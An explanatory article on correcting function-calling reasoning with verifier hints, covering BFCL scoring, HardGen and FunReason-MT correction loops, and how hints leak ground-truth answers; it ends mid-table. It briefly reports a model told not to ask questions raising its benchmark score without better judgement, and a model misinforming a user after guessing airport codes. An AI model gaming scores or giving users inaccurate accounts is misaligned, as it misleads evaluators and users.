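# Correcting function-calling reasoning with verifier hints, and how hints can leak the answer

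## What function calling is and why its reasoning gets corrected

Function calling lets a language model use external software. The model receives a user's request along with descriptions of some tools. When a tool would help, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and gives a value for each input. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's prompt, and the model continues from there. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, treat "function calling" and "tool use" as two names for one ability, which AI agents (models that act for a user over several steps) need.

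Models learn to call functions largely from examples, and other models now write many of those examples, sometimes with mistakes. When an attempt is wrong, a data pipeline can discard it, or it can have a second model that has the correct call explain the error so that the first model can try again. Correcting attempts keeps more examples, but it's less clear what a model trained on them will learn.

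### One purchase, three calls

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Mastery*, give an example small enough to keep in mind. A user asks for air tickets between two towns, Rivermist and Stonebrook. The model has a tool for this, `buy_tickets`, but `buy_tickets` accepts only zip codes and the user has given none. Another tool, `get_zipcode`, turns a town's name into its zip code. So the purchase takes three calls:

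```
get_zipcode(city="Rivermist")                     → "83214"
get_zipcode(city="Stonebrook")                    → "74532"
buy_tickets(zipcodeA="83214", zipcodeB="74532")   → ticket_id "14589"
```

Each line is a function call. The values in parentheses are its arguments, and what follows the arrow is the execution result, the output the tool returns.

The model knows the tools only through their schemas. A tool schema is a machine-readable description that lists the tool's name, its purpose, and the name and type of each argument. For `buy_tickets` it would list two text arguments, `zipcodeA` and `zipcodeB`, and the names have to match to the letter. (Hao and colleagues print a second version of the example in which the arguments have the names `cityA_zipcode` and `cityB_zipcode`. Software built for one version would reject calls written for the other.)

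Before calling any function, a reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought. In a good one, the model would notice that this request gives town names but the schema requires zip codes, and would plan two lookups before the purchase. The model can still make the wrong calls after planning correctly. *FunReason-MT Technical Report* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team, includes a chain of thought for this same request that correctly puts the lookups first. In the answer that follows, the model sends all three calls in one batch and fills in the zip codes 12345 and 67890, which no tool had returned.

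That answer is judged wrong against the ground-truth call, which is the call or sequence of calls that a data pipeline treats as correct for a request. The pipelines in these two papers, HardGen and FunReason-MT, run the tools first and then have a model write a request that the recorded calls would satisfy. The recorded calls are one solution among several, so a strict comparison might reject an answer that gets the towns' zip codes in a different order, even though the order doesn't matter to the user.

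The ticket request is a single turn, which consists of one user message and everything the model does in response. In a multi-turn task, the user sends further messages, and what the model should do depends on the state left by earlier calls. In another example from Hao and colleagues, the user first asks for a list of all files under the current folder, then for the contents of two of them, which are in different subfolders. The tools that print files work only in the current folder, so the model has to use the earlier list to find the files and change folders twice, although the user didn't ask it to change folders.

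### Two ways of training on calls

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts. An example for the ticket request would contain the request, the schemas, a chain of thought and the calls. Training makes the model more likely to write that chain of thought and those calls.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own attempts and strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward is checkable when a program can compute it by comparison, with nobody judging quality. Hao and colleagues use the simplest kind. For a model's output *o* and a ground truth *g*,

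$$R(o,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o \text{ has the right format and its calls match } g \text{ exactly}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the ground truth contains no call, the output scores 1 only if it also contains no call. There is no partial credit, so two correct lookups followed by a purchase with the towns swapped would score the same as gibberish.

The two methods weight the reasoning text very differently. Under SFT, the model learns to copy the example's chain of thought word for word, including any odd step that a hint introduced. The 0/1 reward checks that reasoning appears in the prescribed template, but the content of that reasoning affects the reward only through the call it leads to.

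### What BFCL measures

Most results in this area are scores on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil and colleagues built. Version 3 covers single requests and multi-turn conversations, and version 4 adds tasks that require web search and memory. *BFCL-v4*, a documentation page for the benchmarking toolkit EvalScope, gives version 4's scoring weights.

| Part of version 4 | What the model faces | Weight |
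|---|---|---|
| Non-live | Single requests written by the benchmark's authors | 10% |
| Live | Single requests contributed by users | 10% |
| Hallucination | Requests that none of the offered functions fits | 10% |
| Multi-turn | Scripted conversations with simulated systems | 30% |
| Agentic | Web search and memory | 40% |

Web search and memory count equally within the agentic part (*ImproveAnyTask*, 2026). In the memory tasks, the model works from a stored snapshot instead of the chat history (*AgenticQwen*, 2026).

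For single requests, the scorer parses the call into its syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares the tree with a reference. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists the variants: one function on offer, several to choose from, several calls at once, or no suitable function, where the correct response is to call nothing. A model that is bad at making calls can also score well on that last variant. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), the small model Minerva-7B scored 99.9% on hallucination and zero on every other part because it hardly ever managed to call anything.

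Multi-turn scoring, which *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes in detail, is more involved. The 800 items are split into four categories of 200. The base category gives the model everything it needs, and the long-context category does the same in a longer dialogue. The other two withhold a function or a parameter value on one turn and supply it on the next. After each turn, the scorer compares the simulated world produced by the model's calls with the one produced by the reference calls, and checks that the model has obtained every value the reference calls returned. The model fails the whole item if it fails either check on any turn, or if it makes no call on a turn where the reference has one.

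Multi-turn function calling is much harder than making single calls. In the EngGPT2 comparison, Llama-3.1-8B got 85.2% of the non-live requests right but 7.4% of the multi-turn items. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) also reports that, on version 4, a model can score close to the maximum on non-live calls and still fail at multi-turn ones.

Liu and Han found that the multi-turn scorer skips the turn where information is missing, although the benchmark's task definition calls for the model to ask for it there. When they added one line to gpt-5.4's input telling it to act and not to ask questions, its official score rose by 13.5 and 16.0 points on the two categories with missing information and by 23.5 points on a matched set of base items. Its accuracy at deciding when to act barely changed (+1.1 points, with an interval that includes zero). A higher multi-turn score in training results can therefore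 come from a greater readiness to act, without better reasoning. The scorer also makes ordinary errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), people re-judged runs from four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL, and Liu and Han cite its figure of 18.5% disagreement between scorer and human.

The papers also calculate "overall" scores differently. The version 3 overall scores in Hao and colleagues equal the unweighted average of the non-live, live and multi-turn scores. Xu and colleagues report a version 4 "overall" of 15.10 for their best model, but this averages only web search and memory, which make up the agentic 40% of the official formula.

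The ticket example probably comes from BFCL's simulated world. Liu and Han mention that BFCL's reference calls look up zip codes and distances, among other things, and *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) includes a tool-use request in which Rivermist has the same zip code, 83214. If so, the training examples and the test share some details, and a higher score is weaker evidence of a general skill than it appears.

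### Why hard examples are scarce

Ticket examples are easy to produce by the thousand if the request tells the model to look up both zip codes and then buy the tickets with them. Hao and colleagues call this the easy query. The hard query just asks for tickets between Rivermist and Stonebrook. Both require the same calls, but only the hard query makes the model work out that it needs the lookups, and real users tend to ask this way.

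Xu and colleagues give several reasons why the usual methods of making data yield few hard queries. Picking tools at random seldom produces a chain in which one tool depends on another. Having models play the user and the assistant tends to produce conversations that go smoothly. A model that writes a request while looking at a list of calls tends to narrate the list, which reveals the steps. A good hard query also needs correct reasoning to go with it, and models often fail to write that in an environment they have not seen before.

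Hao and colleagues argue for this account more than they measure it, and the remedy they propose is their own pipeline. They do have evidence that hard queries help. When they trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B by RL, its BFCL multi-turn score was 63.13 with hard queries in the training data and 54.38 without them. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 40.13 and 32.23. Single-request scores were also three to five points higher with hard queries.

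Scarcity makes failed attempts expensive. The cheapest way to get correct reasoning is to let a model try each request a few times, keep what matches the ground truth and discard the rest. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

With three attempts, a request that the model gets right 90% of the time passes the filter 99.9% of the time, while one it gets right 10% of the time passes 27% of the time. Long chains pass less often because every call has to be right. At 70% per call and one attempt per task, a three-call task passes about a third of the time and an eight-call task about 6%. The filter therefore removes wrong answers, but also most of the requests that the model could not already handle, which are the ones it had most to learn from. Such requests can be common. When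 Hao and colleagues tested two small models on queries built around 2,095 tools, both models failed on 1,204 of the tools.

RL has a similar problem. Hao and colleagues have the model write 16 attempts per request. If all 16 earn zero, a method that rates each attempt against the group's average rates them all equally, and the model learns nothing from that request.

### Feedback, and who is able to give it

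Letting a model retry with comments on its last attempt goes back at least to three papers from 2023. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent that failed a task wrote itself a note about what went wrong and read it before trying again. Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, had a single model draft, criticise and revise its own text without outside information. CRITIC, by Gou and colleagues, based the criticism on the output of tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. These methods improved the model's output when it was answering, without changing its weights. HardGen and FunReason-MT use the loop to generate training data, and they give the critic the ground-truth call.

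That last change is large because a deployed model gets a different kind of feedback, the errors that tools return. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces*, a call to start a car's engine fails with an error indicating that the doors must be locked first. The assistant then asks the user to lock them, although it has a tool for locking doors. The error was useful, but the assistant still had to work out what to do about it. Such an error depends only on the call and the state of the world, so the model should get the same help after training.

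However, tool errors miss many mistakes. If a model passes "Rivermist" to `buy_tickets` instead of a zip code, a well-built tool will reject it. But if the model invents the zip code 12345, the tool may sell a ticket to the wrong town and return a result that looks normal. Only a checker that has the ground truth, or at least repeats the lookup, will catch this, which is a strong argument for using one when making training data.

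A checker that can see the correct call can also leak it in a hint. In one hint that Hao and colleagues present as a good example, the checker notes that `buy_tickets` needs zip codes and suggests considering what information to obtain first. A careful reader of the schema could have written that hint without knowing the answer. A hint that supplied the zip codes, 83214 and 74532, would also lead to a correct purchase on the next attempt, and checking the final call would not reveal which kind of hint was given. Either hint would produce a correct call with plausible reasoning that could be used for training, even if the reasoner had copied the zip codes from the hint.

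## Running the correction loop step by step

FunReason-MT (October 2025) and HardGen (January 2026) use nearly the same correction loop. One model, the reasoner, writes a chain of thought and a function call. A program compares the call with the ground truth. If they differ, a second model, the verifier, reads both and writes a hint about the error. The hint goes into the reasoner's prompt, and the reasoner tries again until its call is right or it reaches the attempt limit, $K_{\max}$.

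HardGen uses the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, as both reasoner and verifier, so the verifier is no better at using tools than the reasoner it corrects. Reviewing the attempt afresh may help the verifier a little, but its main advantage is that it has the answer. Parts of that answer reach the reasoner at several points in the loop, starting before the reasoner has made any mistake.

### From recorded calls to a request

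Both pipelines keep a graph of tools in which a link means that one tool needs another to have run before it. A sampler picks a target, say `buy_tickets`, and moves towards it by choosing, among the tools whose prerequisites have already run, the one closest to the target. It executes each tool with sampled argument values. The calls $C$ and the results $E$ that the tools return make up the trace:

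$$\Gamma=(C_1,E_1,C_2,E_2,\dots,C_M,E_M).$$

For the ticket request, $M$ is 3 (two zip code lookups and a purchase). The recorded calls work, since the tools were actually run, but some may serve no purpose because the sampler picks further tools at random after reaching its target.

Next, a model that Hao and colleagues call the Tool Maker describes the whole trace as if it were a single tool. The three ticket calls become `buy_tickets_adv(cityA, cityB)`, with a description that begins "Purchase air tickets between two cities by city names". This "advanced tool" has no code, and the reasoner can't call it. It exists so that another model can write the hard query, which is a request for what the tool would do. That model is given the advanced tool's name, inputs and description, but not the trace, and is told not to name the real tools (which the papers call primitive tools).

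Information can get lost in this process. Suppose the sampler ran a search with a limit of 20 results, but the finished request doesn't mention a limit. Reasoning can't recover the number 20 from the request, but the ground truth is the recorded call, which contains it.

### Help before the first attempt

The reasoner's first prompt contains the hard query, the primitive tools with their schemas, and the description of the advanced tool. Hao and colleagues put the description under the heading "Hint" and tell the reasoner to do what the advanced tool does with the primitive tools. So the reasoner gets its first hint before it makes any error, and that hint was written by a model with access to the ground truth.

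The two papers word this hint differently for the same ticket request. In HardGen, it is only the advanced tool's description, which adds almost nothing to what the user asked for. In FunReason-MT, Xu and colleagues also explain that buying tickets by city name is equivalent to "retrieve the zipcode for a given city" and then buying them with zip codes. This longer hint gives the reasoner the lookups that were deliberately left out of the hard query.

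The list of tools can also help the reasoner. Hao and colleagues write that the first prompt includes the primitive tools that went into the advanced tool. If it includes no others, the reasoner never has to pick `get_zipcode` from among irrelevant tools, as a deployed model would. Their ticket example lists `get_zipcode`, `buy_tickets` and an ellipsis, so there may be others. Anyone building such a pipeline should add irrelevant tools to the list.

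Hao and colleagues tested how much the description matters. Their reasoner produced correct calls 89% of the time within three attempts when it had the description. Without it, none of the three models they tried reached 32%, even with four attempts, and attempts after the second added less than one percentage point. They conclude that models can't reason rigorously about hard queries without the description.

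The 57-point gap probably comes from requests that don't fully specify what the recorded calls did, so the description fills in the missing part. Examples like the ticket request can't explain it, because there the description is nearly a copy of the request. Requests with missing details are more underspecified than hard, and a deployed model, which gets no description, would have to guess. It's unclear whether the verifier still gave hints in the test without descriptions. If it did, those hints helped very little, and the description accounts for most of the loop's success.

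### Attempt, check, hint

HardGen handles one recorded call at a time. At attempt $k$ on call $i$, the reasoner produces a chain of thought and a function call $FC_i^{(k)}$. If $FC_i^{(k)}\neq C_i$, the verifier writes a hint, which the papers call $\text{Error}_i^{(k)}$, and the pipeline appends it to the prompt:

$$\text{Prompt}_i^{(k+1)}=\text{Concat}\big(\text{Prompt}_i^{(k)},\ \text{Error}_i^{(k)}\big).$$

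When the reasoner gets the call right, the pipeline appends the call and its execution result, and the reasoner starts on the next one:

$$\text{Prompt}_{i+1}^{(1)}=\text{Concat}\big(\text{Prompt}_i^{(k)},\ C_i,\ E_i\big).$$

HardGen keeps the trace only if the reasoner gets all $M$ calls right. As pseudocode, with letters at the lines where ground-truth information enters:

```
prompt = hard query + primitive tools + advanced-tool description     # A
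for i = 1 to M:                                                        # B
    for k = 1 to K_max:
        reasoning, call = Reasoner(prompt)
        if call == C_i:                                                # C
            break
        if k == K_max:
            discard the trace and stop
        hint = Verifier(hard query, call, C_i, execution result)       # D
        prompt = prompt + hint
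    save reasoning and call
    prompt = prompt + C_i + E_i                                        # E
keep the trace
```

- At A, the reasoner receives the description and the choice of tools, both of which come from the trace.
- At B, the pipeline knows how many calls the task takes. It asks for another call until it has all of them, so the reasoner never has to decide within the loop whether the job is finished.
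- At C, the reasoner learns whether its call matched. Even a hint with no content would give this away, because the verifier writes one only after a mismatch.
- At D, the verifier has the correct call in front of it and can pass on as much of it as it likes.
- At E, the reasoner sees the tool's real output. A deployed model would get this too, by running the same call, so it's fair help.

Hao and colleagues print the prompts for D. The verifier receives the query, the reasoner's attempt, the ground truth and an execution result. It must identify the type of error (wrong tool, missing call, incorrect parameters, wrong order, type mismatch or missing dependency) and its root cause, then write a hint, defined as "Specific guidance to fix this error without giving the answer directly". The prompt ends with a reminder that hints should be "specific enough to be helpful but general enough to require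 thinking". The published loop has no step to check whether the verifier followed these instructions.

For the next attempt, the reasoner gets a different prompt containing its previous chain of thought, its previous call, the verifier's feedback and, again, the advanced-tool description. The prompt lists questions for the new reasoning to address, including "What was wrong in my previous attempt?" and "What does the feedback tell me?" A reasoner that follows this template will produce a chain of thought that discusses the verifier's feedback, which is odd training material for a model that will never receive such feedback.

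This refinement prompt doesn't quite match the formula. Under the formula, the prompt for the third attempt contains both earlier hints but neither failed call, while the printed template has room for only the latest attempt and the latest feedback. Saving the complete prompt with every attempt is the safest way to know what the reasoner's prompt contained when it wrote a given chain of thought.

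### The ticket request in four attempts

Hao and colleagues use the ticket request as the example in their verifier prompt. The reasoner has called `buy_tickets` without getting the zip codes first. The sample hint points out that the tool takes zip codes and not city names, and ends: "Consider what information you need to obtain first before making the purchase." They don't print what the reasoner does next. Under their formulas, a successful run would go like this:

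| Call | Attempt | Reasoner's call | Recorded call | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | `buy_tickets(zipcodeA="Rivermist", zipcodeB="Stonebrook")` | `get_zipcode(city="Rivermist")` | Mismatch; the verifier writes the hint |
| 1 | 2 | `get_zipcode(city="Rivermist")` | `get_zipcode(city="Rivermist")` | Match; "83214" joins the prompt |
| 2 | 1 | `get_zipcode(city="Stonebrook")` | `get_zipcode(city="Stonebrook")` | Match; "74532" joins the prompt |
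| 3 | 1 | `buy_tickets(zipcodeA="83214", zipcodeB="74532")` | `buy_tickets(zipcodeA="83214", zipcodeB="74532")` | Match; the pipeline keeps the trace |

On the first attempt, the reasoner already has the description, but that doesn't help it here. The verifier then sees the recorded call, `get_zipcode(city="Rivermist")`, and could have quoted it in the hint. The sample hint names neither the tool nor the town, so the reasoner still has to find a tool that turns a town into a zip code. Both zip codes in the final purchase come from the reasoner's own lookups, as they should.

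Calls 2 and 3 look as if the reasoner got them right without correction. But the formulas never remove a hint. Writing out the prompt for the purchase gives

$$\text{Prompt}_3^{(1)}=\text{Concat}\big(\text{Prompt}_1^{(1)},\ \text{Error}_1^{(1)},\ C_1,\ E_1,\ C_2,\ E_2\big),$$

so the reasoner still had the hint about zip codes in view when it planned the second lookup and the purchase. A count of calls that succeeded at the first attempt would include both. To find the reasoning that owes nothing to the verifier, a pipeline has to ask whether any earlier call in the same trace needed a hint.

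The example also shows a mismatch between the formulas, which compare one call with one recorded call, and the reasoner's prompt, which asks for a list of calls. In the chain of thought that Hao and colleagues print as a success, the reasoner sends both lookups together and then buys the tickets. That's sensible, since neither lookup depends on the other, but a literal comparison of this list with $C_1$ would fail. Their code presumably handles lists in a way the paper doesn't describe, so anyone who reimplements the loop has to decide what counts as one attempt.

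### Checking the sequence or checking each call

FunReason-MT's loop looks the same from a distance, but its formulas check an attempt against the whole ground-truth sequence $G=(C_1,C_2,\dots,C_M)$. A function Validate takes the reasoner's output and $G$ and returns Pass or Fail. After a failure, the verifier (Xu and colleagues call it the Critiquing Agent) writes

$$\text{Error}^{(k)}=A_C\big(FC^{(k)},\,G\big),$$

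where $A_C$ is the verifier. By this definition the hint is a function of the wrong call and the complete answer, later calls included. The user's request isn't among the inputs.

| | FunReason-MT | HardGen |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth at each check | The whole sequence $G$ | The next recorded call $C_i$ |
| What the verifier receives | The wrong call and $G$ | The query, the wrong call, the correct call, an execution result |
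| Instruction to withhold the answer | None in print | In the verifier's prompt |
| First hint for the ticket request | Description and breakdown into steps | Description |
| Tool results between calls | Not in the loop's formulas | Added after every correct call |
| Condition for keeping the data | Pass before the attempt limit | All $M$ calls correct |

Checking a whole sequence at once works when the reasoner can know every argument in advance. In the example with files in two subfolders, the order of the calls matters, but the reasoner can write all four together because the file and folder names come from the user's message and an earlier search.

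The ticket request is different because a reasoner that writes all three calls at once must fill in two zip codes before any lookup has run. Xu and colleagues' own sample answer does this and contains invented zip codes. Validate would pass only 83214 and 74532, and the reasoner could find those numbers only in a hint that contains them. As written, the loop can therefore succeed on this request only if a hint leaks the answer. In practice, FunReason-MT may well run the tools between calls, since Xu and colleagues train on trajectories that they split at every assistant response. But their formulas don't include this step, so a reimplementation that follows them exactly would push its verifier towards leaking answers.

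HardGen's call-by-call check removes that pressure because the real zip code is already in the reasoner's prompt by the time it has to write one. The verifier also needs only $C_i$ to diagnose an error at call $i$, so the values in later calls can be withheld from it. Withholding them protects against leaks better than telling the verifier not to reveal them.

### When more than one call is right

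Checking each call more strictly creates a different problem. If the reasoner looks up Stonebrook first, which would serve the user just as well, the attempt fails because $C_1$ is the lookup for Rivermist. The verifier then has to explain an error that doesn't exist. It can choose "wrong order" from its list of error types, but it has no option to reply that both calls are fine.

Nothing in the request or the schemas favours Rivermist. Only the recorded call shows how to fix the mismatch, so a useful hint must leak at least part of it. The reasoner then produces a chain of thought about why Rivermist has to come first. The final call is correct, and the pipeline keeps an invented rule as training data. If the verifier instead follows its instructions and stays vague, the reasoner may use up its attempts, and the pipeline discards a good solution. Exact matching therefore causes leaks as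 well as wasted data.

Order is only one source of such mismatches. *EnvFactory* (2026), which describes another pipeline for training tool-using agents, mentions optional values such as `limit`, which can vary between equally valid runs. Two calls can also mean the same thing but be written differently. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) gives the example of the text "123" and the number 123. It describes a comparison that converts numeric text to numbers, drops empty values and ignores the order of keys, which removed 23.5% of the matching errors. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it needs some care because zip codes can start with a zero. A checker that turns "02139" into 2139 will accept a call that a real ticket tool would reject.

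Despite its strictness, exact matching is practical because it avoids running the tool again. When the reasoner's call equals $C_i$, the pipeline can append the recorded result $E_i$. If the checker accepted the Stonebrook lookup as a valid first call, "83214" would be the wrong zip code to return. A more tolerant check needs a live environment that can run calls the sampler never made.

With such an environment, a checker can check the calls' effects. *RC-GRPO* (2026) requires that the environment end in the same state as under the reference calls, and that every reference call appear somewhere in the attempt. It allows independent calls in any order and extra optional arguments. *StateForge* (2026) uses no reference calls and selects examples for supervised fine-tuning purely by whether they made the right changes to the environment.

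In the ticket request, the second of these checks can miss skipped lookups. Looking up a zip code changes nothing in the environment, so if a hint leaked both zip codes and the reasoner went straight to the purchase, the resulting change would be exactly right and a check on changes alone would accept it. *RC-GRPO*'s rule would reject it because the lookups are missing. Checks on the final state also fail when no change is expected. In one case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed the user on to a human without processing anything. The agent passed the check because the database was unchanged, as expected.

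Rewarding a model for matching one reference sequence can sharply reduce its accuracy on longer tasks. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) used RL with different rewards to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and tested it on tasks that took up to six dependent calls. With a reward for resembling a reference sequence, accuracy was 24% on four-call tasks and zero on tasks with five or six calls. Their own reward uses no reference sequence. It gives credit for valid format, calls that fit the schemas, calls that run without errors and, above all, the right final answer. With this reward, accuracy was at least 90% at every length. They attribute the collapse under the first reward to its penalty for valid alternative sequences.

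Their ablations point to another possible cause. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the credit for error-free execution from their own reward, accuracy fell to 22% on four-call tasks and again to zero on five and six. This version did about as badly, although it compares nothing with a reference sequence and so can't have penalised valid alternatives. The experiment is good evidence for rewarding execution but much weaker evidence that exact matching does harm. It also concerns rewards in RL, where a rejected attempt lowers a score rather than triggering a hint, as it would in a correction loop.

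Sometimes the recorded call is wrong. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user asks how the euro moved against the dollar. The model's call is correct, but the reference call reverses the two currencies. A verifier that receives the reference under the heading "Ground Truth", as HardGen's does, would try to correct the model's call.

To handle this, LoopTool first has a judge model rule on every mismatch. The judge gets the conversation, the tools and two numbered responses, and its prompt doesn't reveal which one is the reference. It decides whether the first, the second, both or neither is correct. If only the reference is wrong, the pipeline replaces it with the model's call. If both are wrong, it discards the example.

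Zhang and colleagues tested LoopTool without the judge, so that the pipeline treated every mismatch as the model's error. After the second round of training, the model scored 43.88 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 49.00 with the judge. This was slightly below its first-round score of 44.62. After the third round, it scored 46.25 without the judge and 49.75 with it. Part of that loss comes from a later stage of LoopTool, which writes new examples modelled on the errors and so carries any wrong reference into more of the training data.

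LoopTool has no correction loop, but its judge would fit into one between the comparison and the hint. The verifier would then write hints only for calls that the judge considers wrong, so the reversed lookups and the swapped currencies would no longer trigger hints that could only reveal the recorded answer. The judge will make mistakes, and continuing from an accepted alternative still requires a live environment.

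## Choosing what a hint may say

When a call really is wrong, the hint can contain anything from only the fact that the call failed to the complete correct call. The pipeline's designer has to decide how much to reveal. The reasoner should work out the call itself, because the student will later learn from its reasoning, but it also needs enough help to get the call right before it reaches the attempt limit.

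### From pass or fail to the full call

Suppose the reasoner skips both lookups and makes up the zip codes: `buy_tickets(zipcodeA="12345", zipcodeB="67890")`. The verifier could respond with any of these hints, which run from least to most revealing:

| What the hint reveals | Hint for the ticket request | What the reasoner still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "The call is wrong." | What is wrong and how to fix it |
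| Which field is wrong | "The values of `zipcodeA` and `zipcodeB` are wrong." | Why they are wrong and where to get the right ones |
| Type of error | "A dependency is missing." | What has to happen before the purchase |
| Missing prerequisite | "Find out the towns' zip codes before buying tickets." | Which tool provides zip codes |
| Right tool | "Call `get_zipcode` first." | What to pass to the tool |
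| Argument value | "The zip code of Rivermist is 83214." | The other zip code |
| Full call | `buy_tickets(zipcodeA="83214", zipcodeB="74532")` | Nothing |

The hints up to and including the type of error describe the wrong call, and those from the missing prerequisite onward describe the right one. For this request, the most harmful step is from naming the right tool to giving the argument value. If a hint names `get_zipcode`, the reasoner still has to run the lookups, so the zip codes in its purchase come from a tool. If the hint includes 83214, the reasoner can skip the lookup, but then it can't honestly explain in its chain of thought where the number came from.

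Some values, such as those in the user's message, are less sensitive. If the reasoner had misspelled Rivermist in a lookup, a hint with the correct spelling would only repeat the user's message. Hints should leave out values that the reasoner was supposed to look up or calculate.

The order in the table is approximate because how much a hint reveals depends on the alternatives. A hint that `buy_tickets` is the wrong tool to start with leaves nine options if the prompt lists ten tools, but it gives away the right tool if the only other one is `get_zipcode`. Error types also vary in how much they reveal. "Incorrect parameters", from HardGen's list, reveals less than the names of the wrong fields, while "missing dependency" reveals more.

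*ToolCritic* (2025) describes a system for correcting tool use in dialogues. The system sorts errors into eight types, including premature calls, wrong required arguments, and wrong optional arguments. Because a premature call often causes argument errors too, the system reports only the main error. This rule is meant to avoid redundant corrections, but it would also limit what a hint reveals. In the ticket request, the main error is that the purchase came too early, and a reasoner that fixes this will get the right zip codes anyway.

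The length of a hint is a poor measure of how much it reveals. A long paragraph about checking one's inputs gives away less than the five digits 83214. *KnowRL* (2026), which studies hints in RL, found that performance jumps when a hint includes certain key pieces of knowledge, rather than rising steadily as the hint gets longer.

### Hints that a deployed model could work out

Hints built from the request, the schemas and the tools' outputs give the reasoner nothing that the trained model will lack. How much such hints can explain depends on the error. *Gecko* (2026), which describes a simulated environment that gives models feedback on their tool calls, separates syntactic errors, which violate the tool's schema, from semantic errors, which fit the schema but make no sense for the task. Four mistakes show the difference:

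- The reasoner uses the argument name `cityA_zipcode`, but the schema has `zipcodeA`. This is a syntactic error, and a program can write a complete hint from the schema alone.
- The reasoner passes "Rivermist" as a zip code. Both are text, so a check of argument types finds nothing unless the schema also asks for five digits. The hint then has to come from the tool's error.
- The reasoner invents the zip code 12345. The call fits the schema, and there may be no error to build a hint from.
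- The reasoner enters an amount in pounds where the tool expects dollars. Any number fits the schema, and the tool stores the wrong budget without complaint.

The last mistake comes from *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a method that changes the feedback a model gets during RL. In the same test conversation, the user asks for the price of a flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook. The model guesses the airport codes RVM and STB, and the tool returns "No available route for the given airports." The model then tells the user that there is no direct flight, but there is one between RMS and SBK for $220. The error message is accurate but misleading, because it doesn't distinguish a missing route from a wrong code. A hint to check the airport codes would solve this. Someone who noticed that the model never looked up the codes could write that hint without seeing the reference calls.

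This kind of feedback can correct more than syntax. *Gecko* examines 47 cases in which a model failed without the simulated environment's feedback and succeeded with it. In the multi-turn cases, the feedback mostly corrected incomplete plans, wrong tools and wrong arguments. Because the cases were selected for success, they show which kinds of errors the feedback can fix but not how often it works.

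A simple test for any hint is whether someone with only the request, the schemas and the tool outputs could have written it. The sample hint that Hao and colleagues give their verifier passes this test. But a hint that passes may still depend partly on the ground truth, because many true remarks can be made about a set of schemas, and a verifier that knows the answer will choose the relevant one.

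The most reliable way to keep the ground truth out of hints is to withhold it from the verifier. *Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for maths problems with images. Its verifier reads the problem and the reasoning so far, then comments after every step. It can still help too much by solving the problem and passing on its solution, but it can't reveal a fact found only in the ground truth.

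But such a verifier misses errors. Sun and colleagues model this with an error probability $\epsilon$ per step and a probability $\delta$ that the verifier overlooks an error. If the verifier never objects to a correct step and the reasoner repairs every error the verifier finds, the chance that all $T$ steps are valid rises from $(1-\epsilon)^T$ to $(1-\epsilon\delta)^T$. With eight steps, a 10% error rate and a verifier that overlooks half the errors, the chance rises from 43% to 66%. For the invented zip code, a verifier without the answer could detect that no tool had returned 12345, but it couldn't determine whether the number was wrong.

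### How far guessing gets with a few hints

A reasoner may succeed after a hint because it has understood its mistake, or because the hint has left fewer options. A small calculation shows how much the second effect can achieve alone. Suppose there are 10 tools, each taking one argument with 8 possible values, so there are 80 possible calls and one is right. A guesser picks calls at random, gets three attempts, and never repeats a guess already shown to be wrong.

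| What the guesser learns after a failed attempt | Chance of success within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Only that the call failed | 3/80 = 3.75% |
| Also which field is wrong | 3/10 × 3/8 = 11.25% |
| Also the right tool | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| Also the right value | 100% |

With pass or fail alone, the guesser tries three different calls out of 80.

When the model also learns which fields are wrong, it can search for the tool and the value separately, keeping any field that is right and changing any that is wrong. It finds the tool within three attempts with probability 3/10 and the value with probability 3/8. The two are independent, so the probability of finding both within three attempts is 3/10 × 3/8 = 9/80, or about 11%.

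If the first failure also reveals the right tool, the guesser only has to find the right value. It tries one value in its first attempt and, if that is wrong, two more with the right tool. It succeeds whenever the right value is among these three of the eight possible values.

If the first failure reveals the value as well, the guesser copies the call in its second attempt and always succeeds.

The guesser never reads a schema or the user's request, yet a hint that names the tool makes it ten times as likely to succeed as a hint that gives only pass or fail. These numbers are only illustrative, since a real reasoner starts far above 1 in 80 and real arguments are rarely equally likely. But a hint can help a real reasoner in the same way, to a smaller degree, whenever the reasoner is unsure between a few options. Its success after a hint is therefore weak evidence that it reasoned its way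 to the call.

A pipeline that keeps only fully correct traces will filter out most lucky guesses on long tasks, but not answers that hints leak in full. If a task requires three correct calls in a row, the guesser gets all of them right 0.14% of the time with hints about the wrong field and 5.3% of the time with hints that name the tool. With hints that give both the tool and the value, it succeeds every time, however many calls the task requires.

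Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, prove a more general result. Their learner must find a hidden sequence of $L$ steps, with $|\mathcal S|$ options for each. Their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the largest number of attempts the learner can make while still learning something new from each. The last column below applies their formulas to three calls with 80 options each, ignoring constant factors.

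| Feedback | Order of growth | Three calls, 80 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^L$ | 512,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert L$ | 240 |
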